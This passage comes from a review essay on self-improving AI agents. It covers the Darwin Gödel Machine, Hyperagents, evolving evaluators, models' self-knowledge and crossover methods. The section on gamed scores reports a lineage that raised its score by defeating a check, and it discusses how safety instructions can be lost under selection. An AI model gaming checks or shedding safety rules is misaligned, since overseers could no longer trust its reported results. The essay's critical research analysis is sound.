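The proposals may explain this. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 proposed the same tool, one for editing a range of lines, in response to three different failures from two software projects. Only 58 percent of proposals were closer in wording to the task that prompted them than to another task the parent had failed, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agent that carries out a proposal never sees the failed task.

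#### How undirected edits can raise the score

Most edits had little net effect. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Rong He estimated that about 6.4 points of this was real variation and the rest was noise from testing.

Selection can produce large gains from such variation. If edits have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of ten edits to one parent will on average be about 10 points better than the parent. If the search could identify that edit every time, three generations would be enough to raise the score from 20 to 50 percent.

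Real searches identify good edits less reliably, so Rong He simulated them. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, and he took their spread, the share of working children and the testing noise from the logs. The program chose parents and kept children by the Darwin Gödel Machine's own rules. Over 2,000 simulations of each SWE-bench run, the best scores were:

| Run | Median in simulation | Middle 90 percent of simulations | Observed |
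|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| First agent makes every edit | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

Selection alone could therefore explain all three results, even if the edits brought no benefit on average. The first two ranges also overlap heavily, so a single run of each can't show that self-editing caused the 11-point gap.

The match gives the explanation limited support because Rong He took the settings for each simulation from the run it was meant to explain, and he presents the match only as a check that the explanation could work. The ranges are also wide enough that a final score of either 40 or 60 percent would have fitted the simulation of the full method.

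#### More working children

Self-editing did have one clear advantage, which was that more attempts produced a working child. On SWE-bench, 49 percent did when agents edited themselves, against 33 percent when the first agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the shares were 75 and 23 percent. The gap on SWE-bench widened between the first and second halves of the runs, as the share rose from 43 to 55 percent with self-editing and fell from 42 to 23 percent without it. As the agents changed, they apparently became harder for the first agent to edit without breaking them.

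This gives selection more candidates, which may explain much of the gap between the two methods. The simulated self-editing run reached a median 7 points higher than the other, even though edits in both simulations had an average effect of zero and nearly the same spread. But the advantage is limited, because raising the share of attempts that produce working children from 43 percent to 100 percent would multiply the number of working children per attempt by only 2.3.

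Rong He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits. In the main SWE-bench run, the average gain did not rise with the parent's score, and it fell by about 2 points every ten generations. This directly challenges the claim that better agents make better edits. However, a high-scoring agent has fewer failures left to repair, and an editor could become more skilled yet gain less each time because the remaining tasks are harder.

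### When feedback did help

Rong He also ran controlled experiments in which the editor saw the failed question and its correct answer. In the first, a model with 4 billion weights answered 180 reasoning questions while following short written instructions. The same model then rewrote the instructions, seeing one failure for each revision. Of 27 revisions, 14 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so the feedback did guide the edits.

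But the average score fell by 19 points, and only 4 of the 27 revisions raised it. Overall, the revisions fixed 28 percent of the earlier failures but broke 31 percent of the correct answers, which had been far more common. Many of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. More lenient scoring cut the average loss to about 10 points.

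Feedback was more useful when many failures had one cause. Rong He added faulty rules to the instructions, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Revisions then repaired 61 percent of the failures that prompted them, compared with 24 percent of other failures, and raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Another faulty rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions prompted by this rule fixed it. In six cases, the model attributed the error to not following the rule, although it had followed the rule exactly, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly.

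A second study used new questions to check whether the gains were real, and put the answer format where the editor couldn't change it. Showing the model its failure on a question raised the repair rate for that question by 20 points compared with showing it a similar failure. For a second small model, Phi-4-mini, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. After eight rounds of revision, accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points when the instructions started with the faulty rounding rule and by less than 1 point when they didn't. The loop therefore did little beyond fixing the planted mistake.

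The most relevant case for coding agents was a program that looked up orders in an invented shop database. Some of its faults affected whole families of questions, such as a tool that read only the first page of a customer's orders. For these faults, seeing another failure from the same family helped the editor as much as seeing the target failure. Edits raised accuracy on new questions by 11 points when the editor was told which part to change, but by about 4 when it rewrote everything. Even without planted faults, the program made systematic errors, such as comparing dollars with cents, and edits to the right part fixed many of them.

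### Selection or better edits

The shop experiment shows the main limit of the reanalysis. If one fault, such as a clumsy file-editing tool, causes every failure, an edit that fixes it helps with all of them equally, and the test finds no directedness. The Darwin Gödel Machine also prompts o1 for general improvements, so good proposals could easily look undirected. Edits that are undirected in this sense are still far from random, because o1 already has a lot of information about which tools help programmers. About half of the self-edits on SWE-bench produced a working agent, while random changes to the code would almost always break it.

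If the edits were helpful in general, though, their average effect should be positive. The average gain in the logs was 1.1 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.2, so the true average could be zero or as high as 3 points. Ten successive edits worth 3 points each would explain the whole rise without any selection. The run with no archive limits the average more tightly, because every working child replaced its parent whatever its score. After 80 rounds its best score was only 23.3 percent, and Rong He calculates that an average gain above about half a point per edit would be hard to reconcile with this. But the agents in that run never became much better than the first one, so this limit may not apply to edits made by better agents.

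All this evidence comes from one system that used models from 2024, and a newer model might diagnose failures much better. The controlled experiments used small models and differed from the Darwin Gödel Machine in several ways at once, so they don't show which difference made the feedback useful.

Even if selection accounted for nearly all of the improvement, the process would still be a form of evolution, since biological mutations are undirected too. But it would not be recursive, because better agents would not find larger improvements. Progress would then depend mostly on how many variants people can afford to create and test, and 80 rounds already cost $22,000. Self-editing does produce a higher share of working children, but this benefit is limited.

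A direct test of whether an evolved agent is a better editor than the first agent would give both the same parents to edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's own comparison, the two editors soon work on different agents. A high clade metaproductivity (CMP) doesn't show that an agent is a better editor either, since its descendants can score well through inheritance alone. Hyperagents, a later system, also makes the improvement procedure itself editable.

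## Whether such systems model and pursue their own improvement

Without being told to, a chess player who keeps losing endgames can notice the weakness, decide that her way of studying is to blame, and change it. To do the same, an AI system would need an accurate picture of what it can and can't do, a way to change its own method of improving, and a tendency to seek improvement when nobody asks for it. A system could have any of these without the others. The evidence is strongest for the ability to change the method.

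### Hyperagents

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, but a fixed step written by people decides what they work on. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that such a system gets better at improving itself only if solving the tasks and improving the agent require the same skills. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

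A *hyperagent* is a single Python program that contains both the task solver and the improver, and it can edit any part of itself. The improver can therefore rewrite the code and instructions that produce the next round of changes. The base model, tasks, scoring and number of rounds stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in one side experiment.

The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task solver makes a single call to the base model and returns the reply. Its improver has a command line, a file editor, and access to earlier results and the number of rounds remaining.

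The main experiments scored each hyperagent on two tasks. In paper review, it reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a formula for scoring the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, which then learns by trial and error to score well. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new formula that would train the robot to raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping rather than just standing tall.

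Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table shows median scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals, on test tasks not used in the search.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, first improver makes every edit | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
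| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 (0–0.510) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates the gain. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, though the base model may already have had some ability to judge papers. Guessing would be right about half the time, and one hyperagent that accepted 99 percent of papers was 49 percent accurate. The best agents were therefore about 20 points better than chance.

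The format problem also affects the main evidence that changes to the improver mattered, which is the comparison with the fixed improver. A median of zero suggests that most fixed-improver runs never produced an agent with usable answers in 100 rounds of editing. The robot task gives a cleaner comparison, because the starting agent could sometimes write a working formula. Hyperagents scored 0.372 there, against 0.213 with the fixed improver, and the intervals don't overlap.

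Without manual adaptation, hyperagents did about as well as the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks, but not significantly better. On the Polyglot programming exercises, their results were similar to those of the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

Some of the edits clearly changed how the system improved itself. Without being told to, hyperagents wrote code to track scores across versions and a memory file for lessons learned. In one set of entries, a hyperagent recorded that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, and that version 66 had become far too lenient, accepting 94 percent of papers. It then set a target of 62 to 64 percent accuracy for the next version. Another hyperagent added a check for lopsided answers, which caught a reviewer that accepted 99 percent of papers. The correction raised that reviewer's accuracy from 49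 to 63 percent.

Stored notes can also be much narrower. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examines the edits that an improver made to a scaffold for command-line tasks. Many recorded known bugs, file paths and sequences of commands for particular tasks. These edits saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, but rarely turned a failure into a success.

### Measuring the improver

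Zhang and colleagues also gave different improvers the same agent to work on and compared the results with a measure called *improvement@k*. An improver *M* starts from a task agent *A* and makes up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants, while *M* itself stays fixed. Then

improvement@*k* = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of *A*).

The best new agent is the one that scores highest on a separate set of validation tasks. If *A* scores 0.20 and the best new agent scores 0.45 after 50 attempts, improvement@50 is 0.25.

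Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents from the earlier runs on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts.

| What the search started with | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Original improver and task agent | 0 (0–0.130) |
| Both from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 (0–0.010) |
| Both from earlier hyperagent runs | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
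| Only the task agent from earlier hyperagent runs | 0.100 (0–0.560) |
| Only the improver from earlier hyperagent runs | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |

The first and last rows compare two improvers given the same starting agent and number of attempts. The evolved improver gained 0.620, while the original gained nothing. This is much more direct evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine provides that a system got better at making improvements, and the ability transferred to a task the improver had not seen.

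But the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format. An improver that had learned to fix formats could gain a lot at once, just by making the base model's existing ability usable. Two other results suggest that this explains much of the difference. In one, the original hyperagent could also edit its improver, and it reached 0.610 on mathematics grading after 200 rounds. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640, which was not significantly higher, so most of their early advantage had disappeared. In the other, an evolved improver started from a good human-designed grader that already produced usable answers. After 200 rounds, the test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, or three more correct grades out of 100. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

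The measure also counts attempts without accounting for the computation each one uses. An evolved improver can call the base model more times per attempt, so some of its advantage may come from using more computation.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they think may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed. They do not claim that the improvement accelerates.

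In the side experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially chose at random. In every run, they reinvented a standard method that gives a bonus to options the search has rarely tried. With the rewritten rules, the average score across the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule, though none of these differences was significant.

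### Evolving the evaluator

Hyperagents can't change how the system scores them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator evolve along with the agents. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too. The search works as follows:

1. It runs in stages called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, scores all the task agents.
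2. Meanwhile, the search evolves rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as grades given by people.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples.
4. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different judges aren't comparable.

The search ranks candidates by the low end of the plausible range for their success rate, to avoid promoting one that was just lucky. With a cutoff at the fifth percentile, an evaluator that is right on 70 of 100 examples scores about 0.62 and ranks above one that is right on 8 of 10, which scores about 0.53.

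This method helped with programming, where tests already provide a score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 68.8 percent of the test tasks at its low reasoning setting. Without changing the model's weights, a search with a fixed evaluator raised this to 75.0 percent, and a search that also evolved a code reviewer raised it to 82.1 percent.

The results are harder to interpret for tasks without an objective score. Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write research papers and had four AI reviewers judge the papers. At about the same search cost, the average acceptance rate was 21.8 percent with a fixed evaluator and 38.8 percent with an evolving one. But the most lenient reviewer accepted 81 percent of the papers from the search with the evolving evaluator, while the strictest accepted 2 percent, and no human reviewers read them. On mathematical proofs,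 the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But the grading panel included a grader from the same search, and without it the averages were 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

The fixed examples keep an evaluator and the agents it scores from drifting toward mutual approval. Even so, a reviewer evolved without the new method accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted, and the resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. People still choose the examples, and the agents can't edit the code that runs the search and calculates the scores.

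### The introspection threshold

These systems find improvements largely by trial and error. A system with a good model of itself could predict which changes would help, and some researchers think lasting self-improvement depends on this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity can only build simpler machines. His design for a self-copying machine includes a blueprint of the whole machine. One part builds a new machine from the blueprint, and another copies the blueprint and gives the copy to the new machine.

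Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a self-improving program has to use its description to simulate itself, not just copy it. They build on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which states that for any computable procedure *f* that turns programs into programs, there is a program *e* that behaves like *f*(*e*). Suppose *f* simulates the program it receives for at most *T* steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. By the theorem, some program does all this to its own code. Without the limit of *T* steps, the simulation might never end.

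Their *introspection threshold* conjecture is that only a system with this structure can keep modifying itself without human intervention. They expect systems below the threshold to accumulate errors and stall. They prove part of the argument in a formal model, showing that a self-contained program that can deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a full description of itself and a part that can read and run it. The proof doesn't show that such a program would improve, since that depends on how it evaluates and modifies itself.

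Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review the evidence and conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable form of self-knowledge. They also find no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. An agent can read its scaffold, but its weights are far too large to fit into the text the model can process at once.

The threshold may matter less in practice than the conjecture suggests. The proof concerns programs that can change everything about themselves, but a system could improve a great deal by changing only some of its parts, as hyperagents did. Outside tests can also make up for poor foresight. Natural selection, for example, improved organisms that had no model of themselves. The conjecture is about systems that improve without outside tests, but a system could reach human-level reasoning with them.

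### How well models predict their own success

The simplest test of self-knowledge is to ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task and then have it try. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. These are separate skills, since a model that predicts 90 percent for every task it solves and 80 percent for every task it fails is overconfident but sorts the tasks perfectly. Newer and larger models were generally no better at sorting, though the Claude models showed some improvement.

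In another experiment, models received nine job offers in a row. A model earned $1 for each accepted task it solved and lost $1 for each one it failed. It had an even chance of solving each task, so accepting every offer earned nothing on average. The models could see the results of their earlier attempts. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more offers, which raised their profits, while some others hardly changed. Every model still predicted success more than half the time.

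Judging finished work is especially relevant to self-improvement, because an agent that can't recognize its failures has little reason to change. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent with the same base model then read each solution, without running any tests, and estimated the chance it was correct.

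| Base model | Solutions that were correct | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Seeing the solution may have made the estimates less informative. For all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after seeing the solution, though the differences were not statistically significant. In one case, an agent first gave a 45 percent chance of success because the task required an exact setting that would be hard to find. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewing agent gave 82 percent, and the solution failed. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions about equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

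*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a more recent model, overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, a smaller error than Kaddour and colleagues had found. Two small models were off by 22 to 41 points, and one of them estimated an 88 percent chance of success on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. The two studies used different tasks, so GLM-5.2's smaller error doesn't prove that models have improved.

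A model could also predict its own performance well without knowing anything specific about itself, by knowing which questions language models usually find hard. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using 20 models and six benchmarks. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, they checked whether the more confident model did better. It rarely did better than chance would predict, and the small advantage disappeared once they accounted for differences in the models' overall success rates. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as its own.

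Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models were working out the problem when asked whether they could solve it. The question isn't settled, because other experiments have used different measures. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. They also cite later work that disputes such privileged access.

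For self-improvement, the most useful predictions are about the effects of a change. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues had an agent rewrite a coding scaffold over ten rounds. With each edit, the agent had to list the failed tasks it expected to fix and the solved tasks it might break. The next round of tests checked these predictions, and the program could undo edits that had not worked. The success rate on the benchmark rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent, with GPT-5.4 as the base model throughout.

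The agent did about five times as well as chance at predicting which tasks its edits would fix, but only about twice as well as chance at predicting which tasks they would break. This was a single run, but it suggests more foresight than the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, in which there was no sign that seeing a failure made the system more likely to repair it. Because the agent predicted damage poorly, an agent can't safely skip the tests, even if it understands why it is making a change.

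### Seeking improvement without being asked

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that systems with almost any goal would try to improve themselves. Better software helps with nearly every goal, and a change to the system keeps helping for as long as the system runs. Even a machine whose only goal was to win at chess would have a reason to improve its play, and to study itself to find out which changes would help. Omohundro called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it.

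The argument that such systems would pursue their own improvement assumes that the system has a lasting goal, knows it can change itself and can foresee the benefit. An agent that only cares about finishing its current repair gains little from a tool that would help with the next hundred. Overconfidence also weakens the incentive. An agent that expects to succeed 77 percent of the time sees room for at most 23 percentage points of improvement, but if its true success rate is 22 percent, it could improve by up to 78. Omohundro expected systems to protect their goals, which could make them cautious about improvements that might alter those goals.

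The experiments so far provide little evidence that these systems have their own drive to improve, because people built that aim into the experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a prompt that requests a plan to improve the agent's coding ability. The starting instruction for hyperagents is only to modify any part of the code, with no mention of improvement. The agents making the changes still set themselves accuracy targets. But they could see earlier scores, and the search favored high-scoring agents as parents, so the experiment can't separate the base model's own tendencies from the effects of selection.

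*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) came closer to testing what agents do without an assigned aim. Szeider gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its notes carried over from one cycle to the next.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent took on a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant behavior. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it reflected on its own nature. The choice depended strongly on the model. The agent took on projects in all three runs with GPT-5 and all three with o3, and reflected on its own nature in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. One Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, then planned a new experiment with broader predictions.

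Some of this resembles the self-study that Omohundro expected. One GPT-5 agent also built a system to manage its knowledge, which could be a modest form of self-improvement. But the agents couldn't edit their own code, and their instructions described them as designed for "continuous exploration". Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training data and design rather than self-awareness.

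A more direct test would give agents a long series of ordinary tasks and permission to edit their own scaffolds, without suggesting that they do so. Edits that slowed them down at first but helped with later tasks would be evidence for the drive. An edit is more useful when more tasks remain, so varying the number of remaining tasks would show whether the agents were responding to the long-term benefit.

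### Gamed scores and safety drift

A system that pursues a higher score may not be pursuing what people wanted the score to measure. For example, one lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by defeating a check. Hyperagents can't edit their evaluator or see the final test tasks, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could still exploit weaknesses in the training score. Better self-knowledge would not prevent this, because an agent that understood its scoring system well might find the weaknesses sooner.

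Safety can also decline without any attempt to cheat. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares the safety of language models before and after training on self-generated data. Safety declined in every model tested, and declined further as training continued. These experiments changed the models' weights, so the results may not carry over to agents that only edit their scaffolds.

Selection on task scores could allow a similar decline in scaffolds. For example, if a variant loses an instruction to ask before deleting files, its score on programming tasks may stay the same, or rise because it finishes sooner. The search then won't reject the variant for this loss, and later versions inherit it. Developers could also require every new version to pass safety tests, but this would protect only the behavior the tests cover.

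## Experiments that recombine agents' programs and models' weights

In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, every new agent has one parent, so a useful tool that appears in one line of descent can't spread to another. Several research groups tried to remove this limit in 2026. Usually, a language model is shown what two or more agents did and writes the change, which avoids having to line up the parents' parts. Few groups swap pieces of code as a genetic algorithm swaps bits. Other researchers work on models' weights, where they can combine two parents by arithmetic.

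### Learning from another agent's attempt

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing which agents to test and edit, but changed the evidence an agent sees when it edits itself. The search picks at random among three operators:

- *Clonal mutation* shows the agent one of its own failed attempts, as earlier systems did.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* shows the agent its attempts at two different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and asks for a pattern. In biology, a reaction norm is the way one genotype turns out in different environments.
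- *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows the agent its failed attempt at a task next to an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line. If both failed, the search edits the agent from the stronger line.

In hybridization, the failing agent looks for a useful practice in the other agent's attempt and writes its own version. For example, if the other agent ran the project's tests before submitting, the failing agent might add a testing step. Despite its name, hybridization is closer to imitation than to sexual reproduction, because the child inherits code from only one parent.

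A simple model explains why comparisons might help. Suppose an agent has many parts, and each task depends on a particular eight of them. After one failure, any of the eight could be at fault. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two parts with the first, and one fault caused both failures, the fault must be in one of those two. But if the failures have separate causes, both shared parts could be fine. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair, but they assume that the comparison is sound, which excludes cases where both shared parts are fine. Their simulations also take the size of the advantage as an input, so they show the benefit that better diagnosis would bring, but not whether comparisons improve diagnosis.

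The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, as the base model. Each search had 200 tests and 24 edits. On a fixed subset of 60 Polyglot programming exercises, the results were:

| Version | Percent solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (clonal mutation only) | 77.9 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine without hybridization | 74.6 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7 |
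| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2 |

Removing hybridization from the full version lowered the score by almost 19 points. But when hybridization was the only operator added to clonal mutation, the gain over the Huxley-Gödel Machine was only about one task, and adding only reaction-norm mutation lost about two. Adding both gained 15 points. The two operators may complement each other, or the full version may have had a lucky search. Noise in the final test is unlikely to explain 15 points, but one good early edit could, because all later agents in that line inherit it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent searches they could run.

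On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 68.3 percent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 73.3 percent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent solved 78.3 percent. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent solved three more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's.

The transfer tests are more informative because they used tasks or models that played no part in the search. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 26.7 percent of a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder repairs in larger projects, compared with 16.7 percent for the starting agent and 13.3 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent. On repairs in a wider range of programming languages, the evolved agent solved 55.0 percent, the starting agent 41.7 percent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 43.3 percent. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a different base model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,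 from 45.0 to 75.0 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold raised it to 70.0 percent, so most of that gain did not depend on the new operators.

### Writing a child from two programs

GRAFT, from November 2026, is closer to true crossover, because the language model that writes the child sees the code of both parents. The agents that Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, evolve are short Python programs that organize calls to a language model. One, for example, has several copies of the model debate an answer. The search works as follows:

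1. It starts with five agents designed by people, scores each on 128 problems and saves records of the runs.
2. To choose a parent, it draws three agents and takes the one with the highest score. It then chooses a different second parent in the same way.
3. A language model receives both programs, their scores, and up to three successful and six failed runs from each. It doesn't see the correct answers.
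4. The model writes a complete new program that should combine useful parts of both parents and add something new.
5. The search keeps the best five programs among the old and new ones. Most searches run for 15 rounds with two children each.

Crossover and mutation therefore happen in the same step, and it can be hard to tell which one helped. Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate the step with the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four given numbers. For the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, an agent might answer 6 × 4, which equals 24 but leaves out two numbers. The child inherits one parent's check that the result is 24. Mutation adds a check that neither parent had, that the answer uses each number once, and only this new check catches the mistake.

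#### Where the lead comes from

Across six sets of test problems, GRAFT's agents averaged 82.0 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for the best competing system, SwarmAgentic. Most of the lead comes from one set of hard calculation questions, on which GRAFT scored 96.5 percent and SwarmAgentic 53.8 percent. On the other five sets, GRAFT averaged 79.1 percent and SwarmAgentic 75.9 percent.

The ranking also depends on which model writes the programs. In a separate test, agents had to find an input that would make a piece of code produce a given output. SwarmAgentic scored 62.0 percent to GRAFT's 53.9 percent when Qwen3.5-35B wrote the programs, but GRAFT led 60.2 to 46.4 percent when gpt-oss-120b wrote them.

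Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran GRAFT without the records of the parents' runs. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the records raised accuracy from 56.7 to 91.6 percent. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the records raised accuracy from 56.7 to 58.0 percent, or by fewer than three of the 200 test puzzles.

Much of the MGSM gain seems to come from output formatting. The failed runs showed that agents were returning answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept, and successful children converted them. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't say how much of the 35-point gain this explains. The hand-designed agents scored only 2.6 to 12.5 percent on these school problems, yet with the same model they all solved over 80 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles, so their low MGSM scores probably reflect formatting more than arithmetic ability. AFlow, a rival method that uses tree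 search instead of crossover, reached 92.0 percent on MGSM.

#### Does crossover itself help?

Both versions of GRAFT in this comparison used two parents. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test a version with one parent, so the comparison does not show what crossover adds.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) did make this comparison in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They evolved system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each problem, while training the model's weights by reinforcement learning, which makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Their mutation operator revises the best prompt after comparing successful and failed attempts. Their crossover operator identifies which prompts did best on which problems, then adds to the best prompt the rules that seem to explain those successes.

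After training on older competition problems, the model solved 45.1 percent of a harder set, compared with 38.8 percent when only the weights changed. However, mutation alone gave about the same final performance as mutation with crossover. This was a limited test of crossover, because the search used it in only about a fifth of the rounds, with just three prompts competing in each. Still, the result suggests that a language model that can diagnose failures may gain little from a second parent, which fits the theoretical point that crossover helps most when mutations are blind.

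### Using the whole population as evidence

Group-Evolving Agents, a system by Zhaotian Weng and colleagues, lets a small group of parents share their task records and past edits. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites its reported score of 71.0 percent on SWE-bench after 30 generations, compared with 56.7 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine after 60 generations with the same Claude models.

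Population-centered evolution uses the records of every agent tested so far. Before an edit, a program tallies all the agents' results on one task. A language model then compares their attempts, describes a pattern and suggests which files to inspect. A second step checks the suggestion against the chosen parent's code and proposes one change. As in the Mendel Gödel Machine, the child inherits code from only one parent.

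In one case, the population had made 17 attempts to repair a fault in the web framework Django. Six succeeded, ten submitted no repair and one changed only the tests. Some earlier edits had allowed more retries but had not reliably solved the problem. The comparison showed that the parent could finish without checking whether it had produced a repair. The child added this check and a limited number of retries.

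Yan and colleagues compared their method with Group-Evolving Agents using the same models, starting agent and number of generations. Their best agent solved 72.1 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7 percent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 68.9 and 90.8 percent for Group-Evolving Agents. In repeated searches, with two runs of each method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, every run of the new method found an agent with a higher search score than any run of Group-Evolving Agents. The new method also used 36 percent fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59 percent fewer on Polyglot, so greater token use doesn't explain its higher scores.

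More records alone did not help much. On the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search, versions that received counts or patterns for the whole population had final scores of 98.3 to 100 percent, compared with 90.0 to 93.3 percent for versions that received separate summaries of every agent's attempt or analyzed only the parents' attempts.

#### Scattered skills or luck

Yan and colleagues started from the observation that a population of agents can solve more tasks than its best member. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the best agent failed nine tasks that other agents in the population solved. They interpret this as evidence that useful abilities are scattered across the population and that evolution should combine them.

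Luck could also produce much of this gap. When Yan and colleagues tested one agent from Group-Evolving Agents five times on the 60 Polyglot tasks, it averaged 92 percent but solved every task at least once. Five identical copies of that agent would therefore seem to have abilities that no single copy had. The same problem affects the new method's best agent, which scored 100 percent during the search but averaged 96 percent over five later tests, where it led by four points.

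The evolved scaffold did transfer well to other models. With seven base models that the search had not used, its success rate on the Polyglot tasks was on average 25.7 percentage points higher than the starting agent's.

### Merging two networks

Merging creates a new model by combining the weights of existing ones. In the simplest version, each weight of the child is an average of the corresponding weights of its parents. If the parents come from the same base model, merging can instead combine the changes each made to that base. For a weight θ and a mixing ratio *r*, the formula is

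θ(child) = θ(base) + (1 − *r*)[θ(A) − θ(base)] + *r*[θ(B) − θ(base)].

If the base weight is 0.50, parent A's is 0.56, parent B's is 0.48 and *r* is 0.25, the child's weight is 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.06 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.54. Different parts of the network can have different ratios, so the child might take most of one layer from A and most of another from B. The calculation needs no training, although finding good ratios requires testing many children.

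#### Why parents usually need a shared ancestor

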